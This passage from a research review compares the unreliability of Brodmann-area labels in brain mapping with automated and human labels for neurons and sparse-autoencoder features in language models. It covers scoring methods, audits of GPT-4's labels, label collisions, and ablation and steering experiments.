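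Most of the rest came from differences between animals. The position of the auditory cortex varied by as much as 1 mm. Corresponding points in two mice were on average 0.41 mm apart from front to back. Two experimenters marking the same mouse differed by 0.11 mm, so measurement error cannot explain the result. Strain, sex and age together accounted for less than half of the front-to-back variation and about a tenth of the vertical variation.

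When Narayanan and colleagues pooled data from all 41 mice, the atlas enclosed most of the functional areas. It correctly showed where the auditory cortex usually is but was a poor guide to any one animal. The percentages do not apply to people, because researchers who study humans align whole brains instead of measuring from the skull. But even with the stained tissue that Talairach and Tournoux lacked, the mouse atlas did not have labels that were reliable for individuals.

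### What follows from a wrong or coarse number

A wrong Brodmann number does the most damage when researchers draw conclusions from it, as they do in reverse inference. Reverse inference means inferring a mental process from the location of a brain activation. For example, if volunteers solve a puzzle in a scanner and the results table lists "BA 45", a researcher who knows that area 45 is linked to speech might conclude that the volunteers were silently talking themselves through it.

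Even with a correct label, this conclusion depends on how selective the area is. Suppose an area becomes active in 80% of language studies and 40% of all other studies, and that half of all studies involve language. Of every 100 studies, the area would be active in 40 language studies and 20 others, so activation there would raise the probability that language was involved only from 50% to 67%. If the peak was in a neighbouring area, the calculation uses the wrong area's figures.

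A coarse label also makes reverse inference harder, as in Devlin and Poldrack's example of area 37, where faces, objects and written words activate different parts. If a third of the relevant studies used each type of picture, a reader who knew the exact location could make a good guess at what the volunteers saw, while a reader who knew only "BA 37" would have a one in three chance of being right. This problem arises even when the label is in the right place, because the area is too large and varied for the inference.

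Areas 44 and 45 may have the same problem. In *Broca's Region*, Amunts, Lenzen and colleagues (2010) measured six types of receptor (the molecules through which nerve cells receive chemical signals) in eight post-mortem brains. They used the receptor patterns to divide each area into two parts and found three previously unknown areas nearby.

A main reason for using Brodmann numbers was to compare humans with monkeys, and those comparisons are also at risk. *Dorsolateral prefrontal cortex* (1999) compared human and macaque tissue and found that only a restricted part of the monkey cortex that anatomists had called area 46 matched human area 46. A researcher could correctly identify a peak as human area 46 and still look up the connections of monkey cortex that doesn't match it.

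### Were any published conclusions wrong?

The tissue studies show that the borders between brain areas often don't line up with sulcal landmarks. There seem to be few documented cases of a published conclusion about brain function later being shown false because of this mismatch, and none of the studies described here identifies a clear one.

Some papers come close to showing that a reported finding was wrong. Rajkowska and Goldman-Rakic showed that findings reported in area 9 could have been in area 45 or 46, which makes the findings ambiguous but not necessarily wrong. Amunts, Lenzen and colleagues describe earlier work that used maps from stained brains to check activations near Broca's region. One of the tasks was to imagine a movement, and some of the activations covered area 6, which helps to plan movements, as well as area 44. That weakens any claim that the task specifically involved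 Broca's region, though the activations still included area 44.

Poor labels may also have obscured a difference between men and women. Evidence on whether areas 44 and 45 differ between the sexes had been inconclusive, and *Sexual dimorphism of Broca's region* suggests this may be because the areas are so difficult to locate on MRI scans. The researchers combined scans of 50 men and 50 women with probabilities taken from stained tissue, and found more grey matter in these areas in women.

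*Consequences of large interindividual variability for human brain atlases* likewise warns that numbers from the Talairach atlas "can lead to erroneous results" and to wrong hypotheses about brain disorders. The warning is reasonable, but it doesn't show how many errors occurred.

There are two plausible reasons why documented cases are rare. One is that the errors are hard to detect, because proving that a peak had the wrong Brodmann number would require stained tissue from the volunteers. The other is that many conclusions did not depend on the number. Researchers usually also printed coordinates and the name of a gyrus, so others could compare scanning studies without the number. Claims about cell layers, or about the connections of the matching area in a monkey, did depend on it.

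## How do network features get their labels, and do the labels predict when a feature is active?

A feature label is much easier to check than a Brodmann number, which researchers could not check in a living volunteer. Anyone with access to the network can run it on any text and record exactly when the feature is active. The difficulty is that an SAE typically learns between 16,384 and 262,144 features, according to *DECODE* (2026), a paper on diagnosing faulty labels, and researchers who inspect features by hand usually look at about a hundred. They leave the rest to language models, which write the labels and usually score them too.

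### From activations to a stored label

People and language models can follow the same basic procedure. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, automated it as follows:

1. They ran a language model on a sample of 10 million tokens (words and word fragments) and recorded where each SAE feature was active.
2. For each feature, they picked 40 passages of 32 tokens in which it was active.
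3. They gave these passages to a second language model, with the active tokens marked, and asked it to describe the pattern. One feature was active in "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat", among other phrases. Its label began "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change".
4. They gave the label and a mixture of passages to a language model, which had to predict where the feature would be active. Comparing these predictions with the recorded activations gave the label its score.

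Writing a million labels this way would cost about $200. People write labels far more slowly. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a human expert labelled 100 neurons in a Llama model, taking about 3.6 minutes per neuron. At that speed, one person would need roughly 27,500 hours to label all 458,752 neurons that the team labelled by machine.

Researchers store labels in public databases such as Neuronpedia, and others build on them. For example, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, trained language models to label a feature from its direction alone, using machine-written Neuronpedia labels as the correct answers. They found that the stored labels "vary substantially in reliability" and first used a language model to filter out the poor ones. After this filtering, their largest model, working on an early layer, agreed with the stored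 label for 52% to 81% of features, depending on the test set.

Meng and colleagues point out that this agreement doesn't show that a label is correct, because the stored labels were themselves inferred from examples. The test of the Talairach Daemon against published Brodmann numbers had the same weakness.

### One BERT neuron with three apparent meanings

Before SAEs became popular, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues at Google found that top-activating examples could mislead a careful reader. Their 2021 paper, *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied an earlier language model whose final layer represents a sentence as 768 numbers. They treated each number as a neuron, ran BERT on several datasets, and read the ten sentences from each dataset that activated a neuron most strongly. People wrote all the descriptions.

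The examples that activated neuron 221 most strongly differed between datasets. In a set of 164,246 Quora questions, they asked about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, they described historical events and began with a date. In a sample of sentences from novels, they included characters pulling a document from a briefcase and a business card from a pocket. A researcher who had only the Quora questions could have labelled the neuron "meanings of songs", and all the top examples would have supported the label.

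To find out how common this was, the team prepared sets of ten sentences. Each set contained the top examples for a neuron, the top examples for a random direction, or random sentences. Two people read each set without knowing which kind it was.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets in which both readers found a pattern |
|---|---|
| Top examples for a neuron | 20 of 25 (80%) |
| Top examples for a random direction | 27 of 33 (82%) |
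| Random sentences | 4 of 29 (14%) |

The patterns were usually present in the sentences, but they changed with the dataset. Neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across the study's four datasets. Random directions looked as meaningful as neurons, although nobody had reason to think that BERT used them. A clear pattern in ten top examples was therefore weak evidence that a neuron stood for something.

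Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion to three causes. Each dataset occupied its own region of BERT's space of possible activations, so different datasets supplied different kinds of top example. Within a region, similar sentences lay close together, so the ten sentences furthest along almost any direction tended to be neighbours and share a topic. The readers also differed in how readily they saw patterns. One reported 23 patterns in 40 sets, while another reported 40 patterns in 25 sets.

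For about 2% of the neuron-word pairs the team checked, however, the word became steadily more common or steadily rarer in all four datasets as the neuron's activation rose. Chance would produce far fewer such pairs. The team advised researchers to test any interpretation on several datasets.

The choice of text still affects which SAE features appear active. When Paulo and colleagues ran a large SAE for the model Gemma 2 9B on their 10-million-token sample, 15% of the features in a typical layer were never active, compared with 1% on text closer to the SAE's training data. A feature that looks dead or narrow in one sample may be active on other text.

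### GPT-4 labels for GPT-2 XL

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 instead of a human reader to label all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller and older language model. According to *Automated Interpretability* (2024), Atkinson and Feucht's notes for a university class, Bills and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts and, for each neuron, gave GPT-4 the 20 that activated it most strongly. GPT-4 then wrote a short label.

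To score the label, the team gave it to GPT-4 again, without the activations, and had it predict how strongly the neuron would respond to each token in a set of texts. This is called simulation, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. A perfect prediction scores 1, and a prediction unrelated to the neuron's behaviour scores about 0. Most neurons are inactive on most text, so a random sample might contain no activations, and the team also used a mixture of top-activating and random texts.

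Most labels scored poorly. The average was 0.151, according to Choi and colleagues, and scores fell in later layers and in larger models. However, more than 1,000 labels scored at least 0.8. In its announcement, which shares the title *Language models can explain neurons in language models* with the paper, OpenAI says these labels account for most of their neurons' top-activating behaviour, "according to GPT-4".

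The announcement also warned that many neurons might be too complicated for a short description, and that a label with a high score might fail on unfamiliar kinds of text because it described only a correlation.

The low scores were partly due to labelling single neurons. Atkinson and Feucht report that Bills and colleagues also started from random directions in one layer and adjusted them until GPT-4 could predict their activations well. These directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the neurons in the same layer. This gives some support for labelling directions instead of neurons, though the team had adjusted the directions to raise that score.

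### An audit of the best-scored labels

A label that scored 0.8 was among the best 0.6% of the GPT-4 labels. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) randomly sampled 300 of the about 1,700 labels in this group and checked each one in two directions.

First they looked for inputs that should have activated the neuron but didn't. For a label such as "colour-related words", they had the language model GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted it and write a sentence around each one, then ran GPT-2 XL on the sentences. Next they looked for activations the label had missed. They searched a large body of text for tokens that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether each one fitted the label. They checked the test sentences by hand and found more than 95% of them valid.

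The results can be put as two fractions:

- precision, the share of inputs fitting the label on which the neuron was active, averaged 0.64;
- recall, the share of inputs activating the neuron that fitted the label, averaged 0.50.

The neuron was inactive on about a third of the words its label covered, and the label covered only half of the words that activated the neuron. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall as 2PR/(P + R), averaged 0.56. Labels paired with random neurons scored zero, so the GPT-4 labels contained some information about their neurons.

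The individual mistakes are more informative than the averages. GPT-4 labelled one neuron "days of the week", but the neuron was also consistently active on "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed the word "on". When it was inactive on the name of a day, that name did not follow "on". Anyone reading only top examples such as "on Wednesday" could easily miss that the preposition matters. Another neuron, labelled "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", responded about as strongly to words such as "major" and "enormous". Huang and colleagues inspected 100 labels by hand and found at least six such confusions between opposites. But most of the missed activations formed coherent groups unrelated to the label, as one would expect of polysemantic neurons.

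Some labels were too vague to test precisely. More than 30% of the labels in the full GPT-4 collection contained the phrase "related to". The label "mentions of pizza and related food items", for example, could cover all Italian food, the ingredients of pizza, or both.

The GPT-4 score did not help to identify the better labels within the sample, as its correlation with F1 was −0.1. All 300 labels had scored at least 0.8, however, and restricting scores to a narrow range usually weakens a correlation, so a label scoring 0.9 may still be better than one scoring 0.1. But a researcher who kept only labels above 0.8 could not use the remaining differences in score to find the most accurate ones.

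The audit was also strict in counting a neuron as active at any value above zero, since GPT-4 had written its labels from the strongest activations. Some of the missed inputs may have activated the neuron only weakly, which the label was never meant to explain. Huang and colleagues separately tested whether the labels described what the neurons do, rather than when they are active. They changed the neurons' values and found little evidence that the labels described the effects.

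### How a wrong label can get a perfect score

Huang and colleagues give an example of how a label can score well and still be wrong. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000", but its label is "years 2000 and 2001". The score uses ten texts, the five that activate the neuron most and five random ones. The first five all contain "2000", so the label correctly predicts that the neuron is active on them. The mistake can affect the score only if one of the random texts contains "2001".

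If a share p of all texts contain "2001", the chance that at least one of five random texts does is

1 − (1 − p)⁵,

which is close to 5p when p is small.

| Share of texts containing "2001" | Chance that the five random texts expose the error |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 4.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.05% |

If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the wrong label gets a perfect score 99.5% of the time. A researcher would need about 700 random texts for an even chance of finding the error.

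Finding a counterexample might not lower the score by much. Suppose one random text contains "2001" but the feature is inactive on it. If we count the feature as either active or inactive on each text, the label predicts activity on six texts when the feature is active on only five. The correlation falls from 1 to about 0.82, which still puts the label in the group that Huang and colleagues audited.

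Their own test would reveal the mistake because it draws its examples from the label. About half the sentences would contain "2001", and the neuron would be inactive on all of those, so precision would be 0.5. A test on random text could miss the mistake, since random text almost never contains the cases that would prove a narrow label wrong.

### Wider examples and newer scores

A label can fail by being too broad or too narrow. EleutherAI, a research group that released a set of labelling tools in 2024, gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Suppose a text contains "stop" 100 times, including 40 times after "don't" and 10 times after "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" covers all 50 activations but also 50 uses on which the feature is inactive, so its recall is 1 and its precision is 0.5. The label "'stop' after 'don't'" has a precision of 1 but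 misses the 10 activations after "won't", so its recall is 0.8.

Simulation scores favour broad labels because they reward finding activations more than ruling out near misses. EleutherAI, along with Paulo and colleagues, therefore developed alternatives. In detection, a language model receives a label and several passages and decides which passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, the model also sees marks around certain tokens and decides whether those tokens activate the feature. A label that names the right word but misses the context may score well on fuzzing but worse on detection.

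Both methods require little enough compute to test weak activations as well as strong ones, and those tests exposed a problem with labels written from top examples alone. Such labels tended to be concise and accurate for the strongest activations but missed much of the rest. Labels written from a wider sample covered more cases, though Paulo and colleagues found that some became too broad to be useful. *NeuronScope* (2026), which concerns polysemantic neurons, instead attributes some vague labels to forcing several patterns into one description. Its method divides the patterns into groups and describes each group separately.

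Detection does not solve the problem of the missing "2001", because EleutherAI's version used only 20 random inactive passages for each feature. If one passage in a thousand contains the case that would expose an error, 20 random passages will include it only about 2% of the time. EleutherAI acknowledged that random counterexamples are weak evidence of precision. It also asked a language model to write new sentences that fitted each label, much as Huang and colleagues had done. For a significant fraction of 300 labels, none of the sentences activated the feature. The language model may have written poor sentences, but some labels probably left out a necessary part of the context.

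Recent labels do better when the task is to recognise a strong activation. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), three people used machine-written labels for 50 features to choose which of two texts activated each feature. One text activated it strongly and the other didn't activate it at all. They were right for 43.67 features on average, whereas guessing would give 25. The test did not include weak activations, which are harder to predict. EleutherAI found that weak activations were less closely related to a feature's apparent meaning, especially in SAEs with fewer features.

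*Beyond Top Activations* (2025) criticises most human evaluations for checking a label only against the inputs that activate a neuron most. Lamsiyah and colleagues rate successful prediction on unseen positive and negative examples as moderate evidence for a label. For stronger evidence, they ask for tests on near misses and proof that the label separates the feature from similar ones. Most of the scores described here provide moderate evidence at best.

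### Do people write better labels than language models?

In its 2023 announcement, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4 gave worse explanations than humans. A year later, EleutherAI compared one researcher's labels for 35 features with language models' labels for 350 and found them similar, although the human sample was too small for a precise comparison. The researcher also hadn't written the labels to score well on detection or fuzzing.

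Choi and colleagues made a more direct comparison on the same 100 neurons. Their machine process generated 25 candidate labels per neuron and kept the one with the highest simulation score. For some neurons, the candidates' scores differed widely. For one that responded to word fragments such as "ab" and "stab", a vague label about technical information scored 0.01, and a label that listed the fragments scored 0.86.

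The human expert, one of the authors, also received scores and could revise each label, but tried only about three labels per neuron. On fresh texts, the machine labels averaged 0.61 and the human labels 0.55. The language model that scored the labels had been trained on machine-written ones, which might have favoured the machine labels. When the team used a language model without that training, both averages fell, but the machine labels still scored slightly higher, at 0.38 compared with 0.34.

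Other comparisons provide weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Atkinson and Feucht describe a study in which machine labels for directions in BERT outscored human ones, and another, using artificial image neurons with known meanings, in which human judges slightly preferred the machine's descriptions to people's. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that a language model beat human users at labelling image features and predicting their activations, but it compared them on only two features. Most users identified the main concepts, "branches" and "water". They found it much harder to predict how strong each activation would be, so their low scores partly reflect the difficulty of the scoring task.

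Averages can hide different kinds of mistake. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) compares human and machine labels for the same features. One human label left out a detail that the machine label included, that the feature responded to first-person verbs about the passage of time. Another machine label appeared to be partly wrong, because the feature's top examples suggested that it responded to verbs used with parts of the body.

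Language models also seem to be reasonable substitutes for people in judging whether a feature has a clear pattern. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) used a test with no labels, in which a judge has to spot the text that does not belong with the others. Across 56 features, a human judge's accuracy had a correlation of 0.84 with that of the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 0.64 with that of a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B.

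By 2024, machine labels predicted activations about as well as human ones, and sometimes better. But most of these comparisons used language models to calculate the scores, and Choi and colleagues scored labels mainly on top-activating examples. A machine label that scores higher than a human label on such a test can still be wrong about near misses, as the audited GPT-4 labels were.

### One label for many features

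Even a label that correctly predicts when a feature is active may not identify that feature, because it may also fit many others. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, counted how often this happened in a public collection of human-written labels. Experts had labelled SAE features from two language models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-70M, for an earlier study of how features work together.

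The collection has 722 features but only 235 different labels. About 82% of the features share their label with at least one other feature. The most common label, "plural nouns", applies to 101 features. McCann describes these as spanning 18 layers, but the accompanying table counts combinations of layer and component type, so there may be fewer than 18 layers.

McCann measured the overlap in bits. One bit of information halves the number of possibilities, so identifying one feature among N equally likely ones takes log₂ N bits. If nₐ features share label a, a reader who knows the label still needs log₂ nₐ bits to find the right one. The information that a label provides on average is therefore

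I = log₂ N − Σ (nₐ/N) log₂ nₐ,

where the sum runs over all the different labels.

Suppose there are eight features. Four are labeled "plural nouns", two "dates", one "French" and one "she". Identifying a feature takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits. A reader who knows the label is "plural nouns" has four possibilities left and needs 2 more bits. A reader needs 1 more bit for "dates" and no more for "French" or "she". On average, the reader needs (4/8 × 2) + (2/8 × 1) = 1.25 more bits, so the labels provide 1.75 of the 3 bits.

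Identifying one of the 722 features takes 9.5 bits of information, and the labels provide 6.65 bits, or 70%. The missing 2.85 bits are the amount needed to choose among about seven equally likely features. The label "plural nouns" alone accounts for about a third of the shortfall.

Ordinary prediction scores test one feature at a time, so they cannot show whether a label distinguishes a feature from its neighbours. If two features have the same label and are active on the same test texts, they get the same score. A score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" would show that the label predicts one feature well, but it might predict 100 others equally well. McCann proposes a separate discrimination score to test for this.

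Shared labels matter most when a researcher draws a conclusion about one feature. "The model uses a plural-noun feature here" could refer to any of 101 features in this collection. Some may respond to plural nouns in algebra, and others to plural nouns in several languages. Features in different layers are also separate parts of the computation, even if they respond to the same words. Of the 106 reused labels, 60 appear in more than one layer.

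The 70% figure should not be applied to feature labels in general. It comes from one collection, and the experts who wrote the labels never intended them as unique names. Most of the common labels concern singular and plural nouns or verbs, so the collection covers a narrow area of grammar in unusual detail, and a random sample of features would probably share fewer labels. The count also has a small discrepancy. McCann gives 470 features for one model and 277 for the other, a total of 747, and mentions removing only one duplicate.

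McCann expects machine-written labels to overlap at least as much but did not measure them. This may be wrong for exact matches. The human labels average about three words, while Paulo and colleagues' machine label about directional movement has 20. Two labels that long are unlikely to match word for word even if they describe the same pattern, so a fair count would have to compare their meanings.

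The experts sometimes recorded their doubts in a separate notes field. Of the 722 features, 70 have such notes, and McCann found hedging words such as "mostly", "mainly" or "except" in 39 of them. One expert limited a "plural nouns" feature mainly to nouns in prepositional phrases and added "not sure if spurious". A feature database that stores only the short label would lose these qualifications, much as the Talairach lookup software dropped the atlas's warning about its Brodmann numbers.

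## Do feature labels say what the feature does inside the model?

A label can correctly predict when a feature is active and still be wrong about what the feature does. Suppose two neurons in a language model are both active on French text, but the next layer uses only one of them. Both would get the label "French text" with the same high score, although the unused one has no effect on the output. Huang and colleagues, who audited neuron labels written by GPT-4, describe this as the difference between information a network encodes and information it uses.

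### Removing, adding and swapping

Researchers test whether a model uses a neuron or feature by changing it while the model runs. They do this in three main ways. Let h be the list of activations at one place in the model, d a feature's direction, and z the feature's activation on the current input.

- **Ablation** removes the feature by replacing h with h − zd.
- **Steering** adds the direction at a chosen strength c, so that h becomes h + cd. A negative c suppresses the feature.
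- **Value swapping** gives a neuron the value it takes on a different input and leaves the rest of the current input alone.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats successful ablation as evidence that the feature is necessary on the inputs tested, and successful steering as evidence that it is sufficient in that context. Steering can bypass the steps that normally activate the feature, so it may produce an effect that never occurs in ordinary use.

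Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, found extreme cases of this in a small artificial network. The network stored some pairs of properties in opposite directions along one line, and the SAE learned a single feature for each line. SAE activations cannot be negative, so that feature was active for one property and never for its opposite. Ablating the feature had no effect on the opposite property, but steering along the reversed direction moved that property 143 to 310 times as much as the average of the others. In a well-trained SAE, 2 of 22 properties had a closely matching feature that was never active when the property was present. In GPT-2 small, an old language model, the same was true of one of the seven concepts with a close match.

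### Swapping values in GPT-2 XL

Huang and colleagues illustrate value swapping with a neuron labelled "years" and the prompt "The year after Y is":

1. Run the model on "The year after 2000 is" and record the neuron's value.
2. Run it on "The year after 2023 is". It should answer 2024.
3. Repeat step 2, but give the neuron the value recorded in step 1.

If the model takes the year from this neuron, the answer should change to 2001. If the answer stays at 2024 or becomes something unrelated, the label does not describe how the model does this task.

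The team tested four concepts (numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations) that covered 27% of GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 XL. The tasks included converting miles to kilometres, putting a verb into the past tense and naming a country's capital. The team ranked the neurons in each layer in three ways: at random, by how confidently GPT-4 had given them a label for the concept, and by how closely their activations tracked the concept in the test inputs. Because one neuron might be too weak to change an answer, they swapped groups of neurons, from the top 1% of a layer up to the whole layer.

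Editing neurons chosen by GPT-4's labels changed the answers about as often as editing neurons chosen at random. The labels beat random choice only for numbers, and even there they did far worse than ranking neurons by their activations.

The layers did contain influential neurons, so a lack of them doesn't explain the failure. Swapping every neuron in a layer affected all the tasks, especially in the first layer, where the 20% that best tracked the concept accounted for 80% of the effect. Ranking neurons by activations had the advantage of using the test inputs themselves, but it shows that a better choice of neurons was possible. The team never found a task in which swapping a single neuron changed the answer, though SAE features might behave differently.

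### Describing a feature by its output

Labels written from top-activating examples describe only the inputs that activate a feature, so they can miss how the feature affects the model's output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active mainly on text about business and financial competition but makes words about war more likely. A label based on its inputs would be "business competition" and one based on its outputs would be "war". Together, the labels suggest that the feature helps the model write phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

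The team tried two ways of describing a feature's effect on the model's output. The first multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final activity into a score for each token, then lists the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. This takes one calculation and no input text, but it doesn't test the feature in a running model. The second amplifies the feature while the model processes 32 short passages, then lists the tokens whose scores change most. A language model then turns either list into a description.

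To test a description against outputs, the team amplified the feature while the model continued open-ended prompts such as "I think", then did the same with two randomly chosen features. A language model then picked which of the three sets of text matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. Descriptions from outputs generally did better on this test, while those from top examples generally did better at predicting activations, with gaps of up to 15% to 30%. Combining the two kinds of evidence usually gave the best results on both tests.

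Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured how often what activates a feature matches its effect on the model's output. For each feature, they listed the 20 tokens its direction most favours. The input score is the share of the feature's top-activating tokens that appear on this list. The output score measures how much amplifying the feature raises the model's chance of writing a listed token.

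Two features in Gemma 2 show how far apart the scores can be:

| Tokens on the list | Input score | Output score | Result of steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| "primary", "Primary" | 0.82 | 0.000005 | No effect at moderate strength; at high strength, "school" over and over |
| "hair", "hairs" | 0 | 0.81 | Fluent text about a girl's messy hair |

The first feature detects the word "primary". Steering with it makes the model continue as if it had just read "primary", rather than write the word. The second feature makes the model write about hair but is not active on the word "hair", so its top-activating tokens would be a poor guide to what it does.

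Few of the 6,800 features that Arad and colleagues sampled scored high on both measures. Input scores were high in the first half of the model, output scores were high in the final third, and both were low in between. This means that a label for a feature's inputs is usually a poor description of its outputs. It doesn't show how many labels are wrong, because a feature that is active on "trade" and promotes "war" would have a low input score even if someone had labelled its inputs perfectly.

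The same study offers a remedy, which is to keep only features with high output scores. With this filter, Arad and colleagues scored 0.55 on a steering benchmark called AxBench at one layer of Gemma 2 9B, where SAE features had previously scored 0.19. Part of the gain came from other differences in their procedure, since they scored 0.29 without the filter. Asking the model in the prompt to write about the concept still did much better, at 1.08. But a later paper, *Steering LLMs?* (2026), argues that SAEs can outperform simple baselines.

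### One feature at five strengths

Researchers often check a label by steering the feature once, at a typical strength. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) argue that this check can miss behaviour that appears at other strengths or when several features change together.

Their main example is a feature in Qwen3-1.7B, a small chat model. They labelled it "AI self-disclaimer" because the examples that activated it most strongly typically began with phrases like "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". They then added the feature to the model's internal activity at five strengths, and at each strength collected 96 answers to eight questions about the model's identity, such as "Are you sentient?". The activity had an average length of about 1,577 before the addition.

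| Steering strength | Answers with a disclaimer | Answers with philosophical vocabulary | Answers flagged as broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1000 | 3.1% | 8.3% | 10.4% |
| −500 | 72.9% | 56.2% | 0% |
| 0 (baseline) | 87.5% | 88.5% | 0% |
| +500 | 34.4% | 61.5% | 0% |
| +1000 | 0% | 1.0% | 2.1% |

Suppressing the feature removed disclaimers, which fits its label. Amplifying a disclaimer feature should leave disclaimers at least as common as before, but they became rarer and then vanished. At +500, the model often wrote in a contemplative voice instead, with lines such as "I ponder on the nature of thought". At +1000, that voice became repetitive.

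The zeros in the last column are misleading because the check detects very short answers and repeated words or characters, but not recycled phrases. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen therefore also measured how varied the vocabulary was. At +500, variety was less than half the baseline level, and only 12 of the 96 answers had no recycled phrases and a reasonably varied vocabulary, compared with 89 at baseline. The voice did change, but in most answers the text also partly broke down.

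A similar feature in Gemma 2 2B gave cleaner results. At a strength of −200, the share of answers with disclaimers fell from 97% to 61%, and the share written in a collective "we" voice rose from 6% to 100%. The vocabulary stayed as varied as before. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen describe the new voice as replacing the disclaimer, but 61% of the answers still had disclaimers, so many must have contained both.

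No one knows how often labels fail in this way. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened 50 Qwen features and found no further convincing case, but they do not conclude that such cases are rare, because Qwen's text was already breaking down at the steering strengths that changed its style. They also based the labels on their own set of model answers, and examples from a large body of text might have shown the contemplative side of the disclaimer feature. No human raters assessed the steered text for coherence.

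### Three features suppressed together

The same study tested the disclaimer feature together with two others, labelled "philosophy-of-mind" and "wonder/cosmos". With any one of them suppressed at −500, the model could still write a tomato soup recipe, explain a car engine and describe how to change a tyre. Suppressing all three at −500 damaged its output on all three tasks, an effect the labels gave no reason to expect. One recipe kept the usual layout but was titled "BASIC TOMOATO SOUP RECIOPLEY" and listed meaningless codes instead of ingredients and quantities. The engine explanation repeated "high-pressure".

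Suppressing three features is also a bigger change than suppressing one. The three directions are nearly at right angles, and their sum is 1.91 times as long as each one, so suppressing all three at −500 makes a change of size 955 or so. A single feature needs a strength of about −1000 to match that, and at −1000 suppressing any one of the three breaks the engine explanation. Suppressing one feature alone is therefore harmless only at the lower strength.

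Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen pushed the model equally far in 50 random directions to separate the effect of the push's size from that of its direction. They also suppressed five other sets of three features, chosen because they were active on ordinary tasks such as the recipe. They then counted the outputs that contained the meaningless codes.

| Change to the model, all of similar size | Outputs with meaningless codes |
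|---|---|
| The three labelled features together | 7 of 72 (9.7%) |
| The philosophy feature alone | 1 of 90 (1.1%) |
| Random directions | 6 of 2,400 (0.25%) |
| Five other sets of three features | 0 of 360 |

The codes were clearly more common with the three labelled features than with random directions, so the size of the change alone does not explain them. The difference from the philosophy feature alone is less certain, because the two margins of error overlap. The other changes also damaged the text, but in a different way. Random directions reduced vocabulary variety by about a third, and the standard check flagged more text as broken for each of the five other sets than for the original three.

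The random-direction result held in two more models. In Gemma 2 2B, amplifying three features together broke 58% of outputs on ordinary tasks, compared with 1.7% for random directions of the same size. In Llama 3.1 8B, suppressing three features together broke 21%, and random directions broke none. But changing a single Llama feature by a matching amount broke 12.5%, and the samples were too small for that difference to show that the combination mattered. The study provides strong evidence that feature directions differ from random ones, but weaker evidence that features have a joint role that testing them one at a time would miss.

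### Does a feature have the same effect every time?

A label such as "France" suggests the feature does much the same thing wherever it is active. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested this in Gemma 2 2B. They removed a feature in up to 64 contexts, recorded how the score of every possible next token changed, and checked whether the changes were in the same direction each time.

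Feature labels rarely described what the features did inside the model. Among features selected for their role in linking cities to countries, only 5 of 7,715 had one consistent effect in the first type of sparse autoencoder (SAE), 14 of 1,167 in the second and 6 of 1,750 in the third. Another 14% to 36% had effects that varied in a more limited, structured way.

A feature's label can be accurate even if the feature's effect varies between prompts. Suppose a feature helps the model copy a word from earlier in the prompt. It would raise the score of "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, even though its function is the same in both. Hoang and colleagues found that features active throughout copying and rule-following tasks behaved this way. "Copies an earlier word" could be an accurate label for such a feature, but a researcher could not use the feature to push the model towards any particular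 word.

In another audit, *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to two Gemma 3 models and looked for SAE features whose activations predicted a wrong answer. They discarded features that mainly tracked the question's format or topic, then changed each remaining feature individually at three places in the prompt.

When Nourbakhsh and colleagues changed these features in the text of the question and answer options, they corrected 0.19% of initially wrong answers, compared with 0.06% for randomly chosen active features. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it has little practical value. About 41,000 interventions turned 35 wrong answers into right ones and 36 right answers into wrong ones. At the last token of the prompt, changing the selected features moved the model's preferences less than changing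 random features did. The team chose features by what they predicted, not by their labels, so the experiment doesn't test labels directly. It shows that a feature can carry information about an error without causing it.

### Why ablation can understate a feature's role

Some of these weak effects may come from the tests. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh et al., 2026) gives two reasons why removing a single feature can understate its importance. An SAE often splits one concept across several features, so the others still carry it. The model also stores the same information at several tokens, and later layers can recover it from a token the researcher didn't change. In a preliminary check, Danilov and colleagues found that removing one feature rarely changed a behaviour they already knew was tied to it.

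Suppose three features each add 2 points to the score of the answer "Paris", for a total of 6, and the next-best answer has 3 points. Removing any one feature leaves "Paris" ahead by 4 to 3, so the answer stays the same and each feature looks irrelevant. Removing two leaves "Paris" with only 2 points, and the answer changes. A researcher can detect a single feature's contribution by recording the scores as well as the final answer, or by removing several features together.

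Hoang and colleagues removed features in groups. In a task where the model had to learn from the prompt which label went with which words, removing nine selected features reduced accuracy from 100% to 18%, while removing nine others with similar activity left it at about 94%. The nine selected features were among those whose individual effects had no consistent direction.

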